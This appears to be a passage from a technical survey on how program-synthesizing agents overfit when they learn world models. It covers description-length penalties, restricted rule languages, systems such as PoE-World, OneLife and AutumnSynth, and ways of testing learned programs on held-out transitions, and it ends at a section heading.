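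The bound can be much higher than the real error rate. The 590-bit program covers 30 of the 39 possible bumps on the original layout, so it gets nine of the 239 moves wrong, or just under 4%. The program does worse once the inner wall moves, but the bound doesn't apply to that case because it holds only for transitions from the same distribution as the data.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet because each step in a trajectory starts where the previous one ended. An agent that paces between two cells for 1,000 steps records 1,000 transitions, but only two distinct ones. Any program that matches those two matches all 1,000, so the factor (1 − ε)^*m* is far below the chance of a lucky match.

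Counting whole episodes as the independent draws makes the bound valid but leaves far fewer samples. If the 1,000 transitions come from 50 separate episodes of 20 steps, *m* falls to 50, and the bound on the chance that a new episode contains an error is above 100% even for the 200-bit program. For an agent like WorldCoder, even the episodes are not independent, because it uses its current program to choose its actions, so its data depend on the programs it has already written.

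### Learners that charge for size

Researchers used such scores to learn world models well before language models could write code. In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007) learned rules for a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. Each rule has an action, conditions and a set of outcomes with probabilities. One outcome can be "noise", which stands for anything the rule doesn't describe. A rule set's score, where higher is better, is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus 0.5 for every literal (a single condition or effect, such as "block X is clear").

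The search begins with one default rule that treats every change as noise. The learner then takes a transition that the default rule covers, writes a rule containing every condition that was true at the time, and removes conditions as long as the score improves. Each new rule starts much like a memorized case, and the penalty on literals makes it more general.

Pasula and colleagues work through an example with three transitions. Each unexplained change lowers the score by 7 points, so the score starts at −21. A first rule raises it to −10.443. Giving that rule a way to refer to the block on top of the target raises it to −10.102, but leaves one transition unexplained. A second rule for that transition raises the score to −4.602.

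The second rule contains three literals, so it adds a length penalty of 1.5 points and avoids a 7-point penalty for leaving the transition unexplained. It happens to be a good general rule: a block placed on a clear block ends up on top of it. But any other three-literal rule that predicted this transition with certainty would have earned the same score, however narrow it was. At these settings, a rule of up to 13 literals improves the score even if it explains only one transition. The penalty for unexplained transitions therefore matters as much as the penalty for code length.

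Pasula and colleagues' learner can also invent concepts, such as the top block of a stack. They recognized that it might invent concepts that pick out individual examples, so they penalize each concept too. Their training transitions start from randomly constructed states instead of following one another in a trajectory, which comes much closer to the independence that the Occam bound assumes. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the problems an agent faces when it has to collect its own data.

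Inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples, has the same problem with special cases. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes overfitting here as oversized programs with extra clauses that cover particular noisy examples. *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) counters this by minimizing the number of literals plus the number of examples the program gets wrong. Adding a two-literal rule that fixes a single example raises this score by one, because it adds two literals and removes one error. Under this score, a rule with more literals than the positive examples it covers can't be part of the best program, so the paper's system, MaxSynth, discards such rules during the search.

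MaxSynth is guaranteed to find a program with the lowest score its rule language allows, but the greedy search used by Pasula and colleagues can get stuck on a rule set that no single change improves. Hocquette and colleagues found in experiments that MaxSynth could cope with moderate noise, up to 30%.

A learner can also do without a length penalty if its language cannot express most special cases. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) presents EMPA, an agent that plays simple video games. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to choose among possible descriptions of a game, but its prior is uniform, so each of the *N* possible descriptions has the same code length of log₂ *N* bits.

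EMPA favors general rules because of what its language can describe. Each rule gives the effect, chosen from 14 types, of an object of one class touching an object of another. A rule's preconditions can refer only to how many of some item the agent has, so no rule can include a branch for cell (3, 2). If an observation contradicts a rule, EMPA treats the rule as missing a condition and proposes the smallest one that explains the observation. It could therefore still infer that a key lets the agent pass through walls, but it could not infer a rule that applies to only one particular piece of wall.

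EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of human players' on 79 of 90 games. However, the games suit its language, and Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit that language less closely.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) lets the language itself change. The system alternates between solving tasks and two kinds of "sleep". In one, it extends its language with reusable functions from the programs it has found. In the other, it trains a neural network on programs sampled from that language to guide later searches.

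A growing library can change which program is shortest. Suppose ten different gridworlds each need the wall rule. Writing it out every time takes 600 bits, while defining it once in 60 bits and calling it in 12 bits per game takes 180. In each new game, calling the rule takes fewer bits than a single literal branch, so the program that uses the rule is shorter as soon as the agent has bumped into one wall. The library doesn't shorten a branch for (3, 2) unless other games have a wall in the same place. This is a good argument for the library of functions that Tang and colleagues propose for WorldCoder.

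### Asking coding agents to simplify

Rodionov gives ARC-AGI-3 agents simplification prompts instead of scoring complexity numerically. A controller sends one short prompt early in a game and, from the second level on, usually sends four in a row, three about the world model and one about the planner. The prompts tell the agent to assume that the real game is simpler than its current explanation and to remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't require.

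This works better as a separate pass because literal branches enter the code one at a time. Each branch adds 15 bits, while the wall rule adds 60, so the branch is always the shorter option in a loop that only compares fixes for the latest failure. Only a pass over the whole program can replace five branches with one rule and save 15 bits.

Rodionov tested the simplification prompts on 25 public games by comparing agents that had to maintain an executable world model with agents that also received the prompts. The scores, which have a maximum of 100, measure how efficiently the agents completed levels compared with people.

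| Model and reasoning effort | Executable model | With simplification prompts | Increase in token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 33.5 | 30.6 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 44.7 | 53.1 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 51.2 | 58.4 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 69.7 | 73.1 | 2.2 times |

The prompts helped in three of the four settings. The weakest agent did worse, which fits Rodionov's warning about simplifying too early. The evidence that simplicity itself caused the gains is limited, because each agent played each game only once and the prompts also gave the agents more time to think. The scores measure how well the agents played, so they show only indirectly whether the code contained fewer memorized cases.

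With GPT-5.5, agents that had to keep only a written description of the game scored 58.9 and 72.5, about the same as those with simplified code. In a follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed every level with a written description and no simplification prompts, although its training data may have included these public games. Simplification seems to offset some of the disadvantage of maintaining a program, but a strong enough model can evidently play these games well without it.

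One instruction in the prompts is to move facts about particular levels out of the rules and into a compact data structure. Moving a list of special cases such as `STAYED` there would leave the total description as long as before, but it would make the list easier to find. Some facts, like the position of the walls, do belong in such a structure.

Another version of the agent replays the recorded game and has to reproduce each final frame exactly. If the agent can't explain a visual detail, it may patch the frame in a separate function. Each patch triggers a warning, and the prompt describes every patch as a sign of a missing mechanic. The separate function is similar to *L*(*D* | *p*), since it lets the agent leave something unexplained without writing it into the rules. This version scored highest in all four settings, but it also came with fixed templates and test programs, so the result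 can't be attributed to the separate function alone.

Simplifying may not help if the agent is committed to the wrong idea. Rodionov's first ARC-AGI-3 agent was already prompted to simplify, and its results still varied greatly between games and runs. Rodionov's possible explanations include that the agent settles too early on a wrong or overly specific model and then keeps refining it. One proposed remedy is to build several models independently and choose among them by how general they are.

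### Where length misleads

The length of a program depends on the language, but switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This constant hardly matters for an enormous record, but it can decide the outcome for 40 moves. If the language has a built-in collision test and the wall rule takes only 20 bits, the rule is shorter than literal branches from the second bump onward. If the rule has to define everything itself and takes 200 bits, it is shorter only from the 14th bump. One could even design a language in which `step_list` is a single word, which is why the Occam bound requires a code fixed in advance.

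The encoding of corrections also matters. In a record of 40 moves, a correction could give the step number instead of the position and action, which would take under 8 bits. The wall rule would then give a shorter description than a list of corrections only if the record contained at least eight distinct bumps.

Counting characters or tokens is a convenient but crude way to measure a program's complexity. Comments and descriptive names make a program longer without changing its predictions, so a length penalty could lead a language model to shorten names and keep the special cases. General-purpose compression removes some of this extra length but has its own bias. Yoran and colleagues measured Python programs by compressing them with gzip, and they attribute part of the programs' excess length to gzip being poorly suited to short Python code. A simple encoding designed for their own small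 language worked better.

Description length favors rules that explain more of the record, so it can exclude a true rule that rarely applies there, even if a planner needs it. One fall through the hidden trapdoor at (7, 3) takes about 15 bits to encode as a correction and 17 as a branch that names the trapdoor's cell, so the best-scoring program omits the trapdoor until someone falls in from a second side. The tiebreak rule in Aguilar Martín's board game is a more serious case. It applied so rarely in random games that including it, at any length, would be unlikely to shorten the total description, even though it often decided games between competent players.

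The best broad test of such scores is *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026), which compared seven scores on more than 1,000 tasks from over 20 domains, including game playing and program synthesis. For each score, the system found a program that was provably the best by that score, so the differences don't come from search failures. No score was best everywhere, but minimizing description length and minimizing errors on the training examples did best overall. Making the program as small as possible sometimes improved its accuracy on new examples and sometimes reduced it.

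Minimizing training errors did well, which may seem surprising because a refinement loop does much the same thing. One possible reason is that the rule languages in these tasks, like EMPA's, already make it hard to list individual cases. If so, the result wouldn't carry over to unrestricted Python, where code can always include a branch for a single observed case.

Hocquette and Cropper also found that description length performed poorly with few positive examples. MaxSynth's score, where lower is better, shows how this can happen. With four positive examples, an empty program gets all four wrong and scores four. A correct rule with five literals scores five, so it is rejected. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a more detailed score, which lets the user state in advance how noisy the examples are likely to be, corrects for unbalanced numbers of positive and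 negative examples, and explicitly favors general programs. But Hocquette and Cropper also cite Kearns and colleagues (1995), who gave evidence that no penalty based only on training errors and the structure of the program can work well at every sample size.

Even with the right score, someone has to find the program, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops). Yoran and colleagues tested how close language models come by giving them sequences of audio, text and DNA data, mostly 128 bytes long, and asking for the shortest Python program that prints each one. They also used synthetic sequences generated by random programs in their small language, so that these sequences had a pattern to find.

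GPT-4o's programs correctly reproduced the natural sequences about 60% of the time and the synthetic sequences 45% of the time. Llama-3.1-405B's did so 22% and 33% of the time. The correct programs were longer on average than the same data compressed with gzip. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs by hand and found that more than 95% of those for natural data just repeated the input, sometimes in roundabout ways, compared with 20% of those for synthetic data.

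They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million synthetic examples. It solved 92.5% of new synthetic sequences but almost none of the natural ones. Its programs for the synthetic sequences were a little over half as long as the gzip versions.

A program that repeats its input is a lookup table, and the models wrote such programs even though the prompt asked for the shortest one. This isn't entirely a failure of the models, since 128 bytes of audio may have no program much shorter than the data. On the synthetic sequences, where short programs did exist, most of the correct programs used the pattern. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and many of their errors were slips such as repeating a number the wrong number of times, so their failure rates are probably weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The tendency to list data when a model can't find the pattern may well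 persist longer than these errors.

### Language-model probabilities as a prior

When a language model writes the program, its probabilities act as a kind of prior. If the model assigns a program probability *P*, the implied description length is −log₂ *P* bits, and arithmetic coding can encode the program in about that many bits. The Occam bound also holds for this length, as long as neither the model's training data nor its prompt included the record.

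This prior favors familiar code more than short code. Many gridworld programs test for walls, so a language model may give such a test a short encoding even if it takes many characters to write. A branch that sends the agent to (1, 1) from one arbitrary cell contains unpredictable numbers, which add bits to its encoding. For an ordinary gridworld, the prior therefore favors `step_rule` over `step_list`, perhaps more strongly than a character count would.

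It helps less when the environment is unusual. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at ARC-AGI-3 games. In some attempts, the agent applied an unsuitable idea from a familiar game. In others, it identified the effect of an action but failed to infer a correct general rule from it.

The prompt of a refinement loop can also undo the preference for general rules. Yoran and colleagues illustrate this with their sequence of 74 numbers, which ends by repeating seven numbers from near the beginning. Encoding the first number of the sequence with the language model takes 11.8 bits. The model assigns a probability of 97% to the correct last number of the repetition, so encoding that number takes 0.04 bits.

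A refinement prompt includes the failed transition, so the model can copy the cell and the action from it. If the model gives each of the two coordinates and the action a probability of 90%, encoding all three takes about half a bit. Without the prompt, these values were hard to predict, which made a literal branch long to encode. With it, they add very little length. The prompt shortens the encoding of the wall rule only if the model recognizes that a wall caused the failure. A language model may therefore be biased toward general rules when it writes a first draft and lose much of that bias when it repairs one.

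One way around this would be to show the model the failed transitions while it writes repairs, then measure the length of each repaired program with a model that can't see them. The coordinates would again count at their full length. The penalty would still favor familiar rules over unfamiliar ones, so it would work best where the environment resembles the code the model learned from.

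## Program structures that leave less room for special cases

A length penalty discourages special cases because they make a program longer. A restricted language like EMPA's can make many of them impossible to write, but someone has to decide in advance which distinctions the language needs.

### Why larger languages overfit more

*Overfitting in Synthesis* makes this idea precise for synthesizers that work from a logical specification and a grammar, which lists the expressions a program may use. In each round, a learner proposes a program that fits the examples so far. A checker either proves the program correct or returns a counterexample, which joins the examples for the next round. The paper defines the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the grammar that match the examples but violate the specification. Enlarging the grammar can add such programs but never removes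 any.

The difference can be large in the grid example. In the original layout, a move starts in one of 60 cells, goes in one of four directions, and happens with or without the key, which makes 480 situations. A lookup-table program specifies "stay" or "move" separately for each one. If all 40 recorded moves are distinct, they determine 40 of these entries, so 2^440 tables fit the record. All but one of those tables are wrong in at least one situation.

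In a smaller language, the choice depends only on what is in the target cell (a wall, the door or open floor) and whether the agent carries the key. This gives six combinations and therefore 64 programs. The record covers two combinations, a wall without the key and open floor without the key, so 16 programs fit it and 15 of those are wrong. Four more moves, one for each remaining combination, would identify the right program. The table language would need a move in each of the 440 remaining situations.

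The paper proves that for any learner and any number of examples smaller than the number of possible inputs, a sufficiently expressive grammar allows a problem that the learner can't solve with that many examples.

The researchers also ran five synthesizers on 180 problems that required a loop invariant (a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats). They used six grammars, ranging from one that allowed only equality tests to one that allowed arbitrary integer arithmetic. Larger grammars made some problems solvable but prevented the synthesizers from solving others within the 30-minute limit. For example, adding multiplication by a constant made one tool, CVC4, fail on 21 problems that it could solve with a smaller grammar.

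A larger grammar also takes longer to search, so they counted rounds in another tool, LoopInvGen, to separate search time from overfitting. When two grammars both led to a solution, the larger one was slower in 65% of comparisons. In 67% of these slower cases, the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests that the search itself took longer. In 27%, the number rose because of overfitting, as the tool proposed more wrong programs that fit the examples. On one problem, it rose from 19 rounds with simple inequalities to 88 with full integer arithmetic.

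One remedy in the paper is to run several copies of a synthesizer in parallel, each with a different grammar, and take the first solution. This reduced failures in all five tools but used a lot of computing time. Hybrid enumeration takes less computing time because it searches the grammars together in a single process and never tries an expression twice. It orders the combinations of grammar and program size by a rough count of the possible expressions. With 5 building blocks and size 3 the count is 5³ = 125, and with 10 building blocks and size 2 it is 10² = 100, so the size-2 programs in the larger grammar come first. On problems from a 2018 competition, LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds. The competition's winner, a tuned version of the same tool, solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

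These methods rely on a checker with access to the specification. The paper's definition doesn't apply when the examples are the whole specification, because any program that matches them is then correct. A world-model synthesizer usually has only the recorded transitions, but the environment does have true rules, so the argument about larger languages still applies. Without a checker to reject a wrong program and trigger another round, the synthesizer keeps that program until a new transition contradicts it.

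### Many small programs multiplied together

*PoE-World* models Atari games with hundreds of short Python functions called experts. Each expert changes one attribute of one type of object when a condition is true. For example, one expert sets the player's vertical velocity to −6 if the action is FIRE and the player is touching a platform. The system converts this into a probability distribution that peaks at −6 and gives every other value a little probability. When the condition is false, the expert gives every value the same probability.

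To predict an attribute, the system raises each expert's probabilities to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

*p*(*v*) ∝ *p*₁(*v*)^θ₁ × *p*₂(*v*)^θ₂ × …

Suppose the agent on the grid tries to move right into a wall. One expert predicts that "right" moves the agent by one cell, and another predicts that a wall stops it. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

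| Horizontal change | Movement expert (weight 1) | Wall expert (weight 2) | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.945 |
| +1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

When there is no wall ahead, the wall expert gives all three values the same probability, so it has no effect on the result. It can therefore override the movement rule when there is a wall, without either function referring to the other.

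The system learns from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. It prompts GPT-4o for possible reasons for each change, then for code that implements each reason. If the player's velocity changes while it touches both a ladder and an unknown object, GPT-4o may propose one expert for each object. The system then chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, subject to a penalty on large weights, and deletes every expert weighted below 0.01.

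This penalty doesn't necessarily remove memorized cases, because it applies to an expert's weight and not to its code. Suppose the wall expert in the table fired at only one recorded bump, which the movement expert got wrong. Starting from zero, each unit of weight would raise the log probability of that bump by about 2.7 and cost 1 in penalty, so the expert would survive. (This assumes a loss that adds up the transitions, as the paper's formula does.)

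Much of the protection comes from the language model's input. In the module that the paper describes in detail, the prompt forbids object IDs and provides a function that tests whether two objects touch. Its sample input lists velocities and contacts but no coordinates that the model could copy into a condition. Effects are less restricted. One expert for a jump lists seven vertical velocities in order (−6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6, 9), which works as long as every such jump follows the same arc.

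The researchers tested the system on Pong, Montezuma's Revenge, and rearranged versions of both for which it had no demonstration. The rearranged Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the rearranged Montezuma's Revenge had a different map with more enemies and ladders. WorldCoder, which writes one large program, used the same planner as the system. PPO is a standard deep reinforcement learning method.

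| Agent | Pong | Rearranged Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Rearranged Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World lost at Pong, but it was the only method to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Its score changed little when the researchers rearranged the games, which is good evidence that its rules don't depend on one layout.

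The prediction results are less clear. On Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's accuracy on the attributes of moving objects fell from 93% on the demonstration to 76% on frames from random play, while WorldCoder's fell from 75% to 58%. PoE-World's small programs were more accurate, but they lost the same 17 points on new data. Some of this drop probably came from situations that the demonstration didn't include. PoE-World scored 83% on the rearranged game.

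PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 but wrongly let the player fly around the map. A score based on code length alone would rank WorldCoder's model higher, even though it is worse. A score that also counts the bits needed to correct wrong predictions would penalize such errors.

### Laws that apply only in some states

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) divides each rule into a precondition and an effect and calls the pair a law. For example, the law for mining stone applies if the player acts while facing stone and has any kind of pickaxe. It predicts only that the player's inventory gains one stone and the tile turns into grass.

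Khan and colleagues' system, OneLife, multiplies weighted predictions much as PoE-World does, but it includes only laws whose preconditions hold and that predict the attribute in question. Each transition updates only the weights of those laws, so a zombie's step doesn't affect the weight of a crafting law. In principle, an expert with a uniform prediction also has no effect, because it cancels out, but they argue that irrelevant experts add noise in complex environments.

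OneLife was tested on a custom version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The system learned from a single episode without rewards. A language model explored the game and survived for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random actions. A separate prompt was then used to generate laws explaining each observed change.

For the test, the researchers wrote short scenarios that exercise particular rules. Some include an action whose precondition isn't met, such as mining stone without a pickaxe, which can expose a law that applies too broadly. The model had to rank 7 to 11 candidate next states, one true and the rest illegal. The mean reciprocal rank averages scores of 1 when the true state ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on.

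| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed to correct a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's weight fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still ranked the true state first less than one time in five. It also identified the better of two plans in all three planning tests, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight. The comparison with WorldCoder provides little evidence about program structure, because WorldCoder assumes a deterministic environment and Crafter is random.

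OneLife's prompt instructs the language model not to refer to individual creatures by ID and to write most changes as relative ones, such as *x* + 1 instead of 7. These are only instructions, and the laws are ordinary Python, so a precondition could still test for one exact position. The laws that Khan and colleagues print tend to be too broad instead. One law makes every skeleton always stand still, another makes every skeleton always move at random, and the fitted weights have to balance the two. Constants can also be wrong. A law for recovering health sets the maximum at 20, although the researchers' test code treats health as running from 0 to 10.

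### Hidden state instead of a list of exceptions

When no visible variable explains an event, a synthesizer may list the times at which the event happened. *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutumnSynth, which adds a hidden variable instead.

AutumnSynth takes a sequence of grid frames and the player's actions. It works out how each object changed between frames, then looks for a trigger for each kind of change, such as a key press or contact between two objects. The trigger has to account for when the change happened and when it didn't.

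In one game, Mario collects coins and spends one on each bullet, but the screen doesn't show how many coins Mario has. Bullets appear at steps 32, 41 and 57. Each one follows a click, but other clicks do nothing, so no visible trigger fits. A program with access to the step number could memorize the times:

```python
if clicked and step in {32, 41, 57}:
    add_bullet()
```

AutumnSynth starts from the closest trigger, which is a click. It then searches for a small automaton, a set of states with events that switch between them, that is in one group of states when a click fires a bullet and in another when it doesn't. The automaton it finds starts at 0, moves up a state when Mario touches a coin, and moves down a state on a click. In Python, the new condition would be:

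```python
if clicked and hidden in {1, 2}:
    add_bullet()
```

The automaton predicts bullets at any time, provided that Mario has one or two coins. It has no state for three coins because Mario never held three in the recorded game. It gives each number of coins its own state and can't express the general rule "add one".

In another game, Coins, a program learned from one recording was correct for an average of 74.8% of a test sequence before its first error. Das and colleagues needed seven recordings to reach 100%, and each additional recording added two rules and two transitions between states. The automaton therefore grows like a lookup table, although a table of coin counts is much more useful than a table of times.

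AutumnSynth reproduced the recordings for 27 of the 30 programs in Das and colleagues' benchmark, 24 of which have hidden state. Of the 27 programs it found, 23 also matched every test sequence. With some adjustments, it also reproduced the recordings for 21 of 27 games from EMPA's benchmark. However, the researchers made the recordings by hand to show as many of the rules as possible, and an exploring agent's record may show fewer of them.

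A hidden variable can also depend on the wrong event. If the grid's record omits the key, a variable that switches between the agent's two visits to the door can explain why only the first visit fails. Picking up the key could have caused the switch, but so could touching the bottom wall, if the agent first did that between the visits. Telling these two causes apart would require a record of another visit to the door.

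### Forbidding coordinates on the grid

Laws like OneLife's can also describe the grid through an interface that hides coordinates. Each precondition receives only the contents of the target cell and whether the agent has the key. Fixed code outside the laws handles positions.

```python
def blocked_by_wall(ahead, has_key):
    return ahead == "wall"

def blocked_by_door(ahead, has_key):
    return ahead == "door" and not has_key
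```

The agent stays put if either function returns true and moves otherwise. This is the language with 64 possible programs. The bumps at (3, 2) and (3, 1) give a law the same inputs, so a law that fits one also predicts the other, and `STAYED` cannot be written. `blocked_by_wall` alone correctly predicts all 239 moves on the layout with the shifted inner wall.

The drawback is that the language also cannot express the hidden trapdoor at (7, 3). The trapdoor's cell looks like any other open floor, and a program in this language must treat all open cells alike. The best program ignores the trapdoor and is wrong only about moves into that cell. But a plan that crosses the cell will fail every time, and more data cannot correct the model.

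Extending the language so that it can express the trapdoor also makes memorizing possible again. If laws could count the cells between the agent and the outer walls, they could identify (7, 3), but also (3, 2). If the synthesizer could place invisible objects on the map, one object would represent the trapdoor, and five invisible barriers would reproduce `STAYED`.

A better option is to search the smaller language first and allow coordinates only if no program in it matches the record. This borrows the idea of nested grammars from *Overfitting in Synthesis*. The five bumps can be matched without coordinates, so the synthesizer never writes `STAYED`. Matching a recorded fall through the trapdoor requires coordinates, so the synthesizer can add a branch for it. This works only if the smaller language can express the ordinary rules. If the record omits the key, no program in the smaller language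 can reproduce the door's behavior, and the larger language may again allow a branch on the step number.

### Small rules with narrow preconditions

Small rules can still memorize observed transitions. Sixteen programs in the restricted language fit the record, and half of them let an agent with the key walk through walls. These eight use only permitted terms, so forbidding coordinates does not exclude them. More data or a preference for simpler preconditions could exclude them.

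A larger vocabulary increases the risk of special-casing. Eight independent yes-or-no relations, such as whether there is a wall to the left or the key is somewhere below, have 256 combinations, more than the 240 moves in the original grid. A rule with eight conditions could in principle single out one move without naming a coordinate. A restricted language therefore also needs a limit on how many conditions a rule can combine, or a penalty for each one.

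Updating the weights of only the laws that apply to a transition may protect narrow laws. If a law applies to a single recorded transition and predicts it correctly, no other transition can lower its weight, and the objective Khan and colleagues describe has no penalty for narrowness. A broad law loses weight whenever it applies and is wrong. The local check in *OPINE-World* (2026) has a related weakness.

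*PoE-World* requires a minimum level of support for the hard constraints it learns to exclude impossible scenes, but not for its experts. It discards any constraint that explains less than 1% of observations, so a constraint has to explain at least ten observations out of 1,000, but only one out of 40.

The ablations, which remove one part of a system to measure its effect, don't directly test memorization. Without hard constraints, PoE-World's planner succeeded in two of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge instead of five, but prediction accuracy barely changed. Without fitted weights, OneLife ranked the true state first 13.0% of the time instead of 18.7%. This shows that the weights help to choose between laws, but it doesn't show whether the laws they suppress were memorized cases.

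The clearest evidence that a larger language causes overfitting is still the experiment with loop invariants, which used older synthesizers that search a grammar. A language model is more likely to write some programs than others, so the number of wrong programs that fit the record may matter less. This could be tested directly by giving a model the same record with and without coordinates, then comparing the resulting programs after moving a wall.

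## Testing on held-out transitions and new experiments

Simplicity scores and restricted languages affect which program a synthesizer writes, but they don't show whether the program has memorized the observed transitions. The usual check is to run it on held-out transitions, which the synthesizer hasn't seen. This exposes a memorized case only if the held-out transitions include a situation where that case gives the wrong answer, which depends mostly on how the tester splits the data.

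### Four ways to split the data

The simplest split holds out individual transitions at random. Suppose a synthesizer receives 800 of 1,000 single moves recorded on the original grid, each from a random free cell in a random direction, excluding the move into the door. It writes a longer version of `step_list` that stores every bump among the 800. The layout allows only 239 different moves, so about 96.5% of the 200 held-out moves also occur in the training data. The program is wrong only on held-out bumps that are missing from the training data, so its expected score is 99.4%. On the layout with the shifted inner wall, the same program scores about 92% and predicts that the agent can walk through that wall.

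Splitting by trajectory holds out whole episodes, which matters when an episode repeats the same transition. Suppose one episode contains ten identical bumps into a stretch of wall that no other episode touches. If the tester holds out 20% of transitions at random, some of the ten almost certainly end up in the training data, and the program can look up the answer for any that were held out. Splitting by trajectory keeps all ten together, so a lookup table gets them all wrong if they fall in the test set. This helps much less when many episodes share one layout, because they will contain mostly the same moves.

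Splitting by level holds out entire layouts, which can catch overfitting to particular levels. An example comes from *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5 played the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and wrote each mechanism it inferred as a small Python rule. In the game ls20, moves use up energy. Two of the agent's rules deducted energy for bumping into a wall only on the two levels where the record contained such a bump. The rules fitted every recorded transition, and a random split would not have exposed them because every recorded bump came from those two levels. Holding out one of the two levels probably would have, since the rules would then have covered only the other.

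Pan and colleagues instead collected new transitions from random play and kept only those from screens absent from the record. The agent's original rules accepted 67–70% of these valid transitions. After a separate pass merged and simplified the rules, they accepted 99.5–99.95%, because the merged rule subtracts energy for every bump. This is more direct evidence than Rodionov's game scores that simplifying can remove memorized cases, although it comes from one game.

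A held-out level may also introduce a new rule. If it adds a locked door that blocks the agent, `step_rule` fails even though it contains no memorized cases. To isolate memorization, a tester can change one feature of a known layout and keep the rules the same, as with the shifted wall. Any new errors then come mostly from code that depends on the old layout.

None of these splits helps if the language model's training data included the environment's source code. Recalling the true rules isn't overfitting, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the method would do in an unfamiliar environment. Dainese and colleagues noticed that some constants in their program for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, resembled code available online. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of their ten games to avoid this problem. Aguilar Martín used a small chess variant published after the model's knowledge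 cutoff and checked that the model could not describe its rules.

### Average accuracy and rare rules

An average over all transitions can hide a complete failure, as it did earlier for `step_list`. The table compares three programs on the layout with the shifted wall. The lookup table here contains all 39 bumps from the original layout.

| Moves tested | Program that ignores walls | Lookup table | `step_rule` |
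|---|---|---|---|
| All 239 moves | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| The 39 moves into any wall | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| The nine moves into the inner wall | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The effect is stronger when the score counts parts of a state separately. In ft09, another ARC-AGI-3 game, a click normally changes 38 cells on a 64 by 64 screen, so a program that predicts no change would get 99% of the cells right. Evaluators should therefore compare a program's score with that of a trivial program, and ideally break the scores down by the kind of event.

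A test can also miss a rule entirely. If a rule matters in a fraction *p* of the situations that the tester samples, the chance that *n* independent test transitions all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 0.01, the chance of missing the rule is 37% with 100 transitions and 5% with 300. On the grid, four of the 240 moves lead onto the hidden trapdoor at (7, 3), so *p* is about 1.7%, and a test of 40 random moves misses the trapdoor about half the time. Catching a rule with 95% probability takes about 3/*p* transitions. If a program makes no errors on *n* independent transitions, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Unlike the Occam bound, this bound doesn't depend on the program's length, because the tester fixes the program before drawing the test data.

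As with the Occam bound, transitions within one game aren't independent, so Aguilar Martín applies the formula to whole games. The tiebreak rule in that board game came up in 2.5% of random games, so the chance that it never appears is 36% in a sample of 40 games, 4.6% in 120, and 0.6% in 200. Rechecking the same 40 games in every round of refinement doesn't lower the 36% chance. Lehrach and colleagues' test set has 10,000 transitions, but they come from 100 games, so a rule that comes up in 1% of games has a 37% chance of never appearing in it.

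Aguilar Martín also multiplies the chance of missing a rule by how much its absence lowers the win rate. Leaving out the tiebreak lowers the win rate by about nine percentage points. For a synthesizer that encodes every rule it has evidence for, the expected drop is therefore 3.3 points with a sample of 40 games and 1.2 points with 80.

The value of *p* depends on who chooses the actions. The tiebreak applies when a game reaches its turn limit. As Aguilar Martín raised this limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%. Among games between competent players, the share stayed between 18% and 28%. As the limit rises, random games therefore become less representative of the games in which a planner will use the program.

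Beacon, a small game Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, is an extreme example of this. A hand-written program contained an incorrect function for inferring the game's hidden state from a player's observations. The function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the agent that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules exposed the error, with four failures in 8,190 checks. A tester often won't have such a planner, but can let the agent plan with the learned program in the real environment and check the resulting transitions.

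### When test results feed back into synthesis

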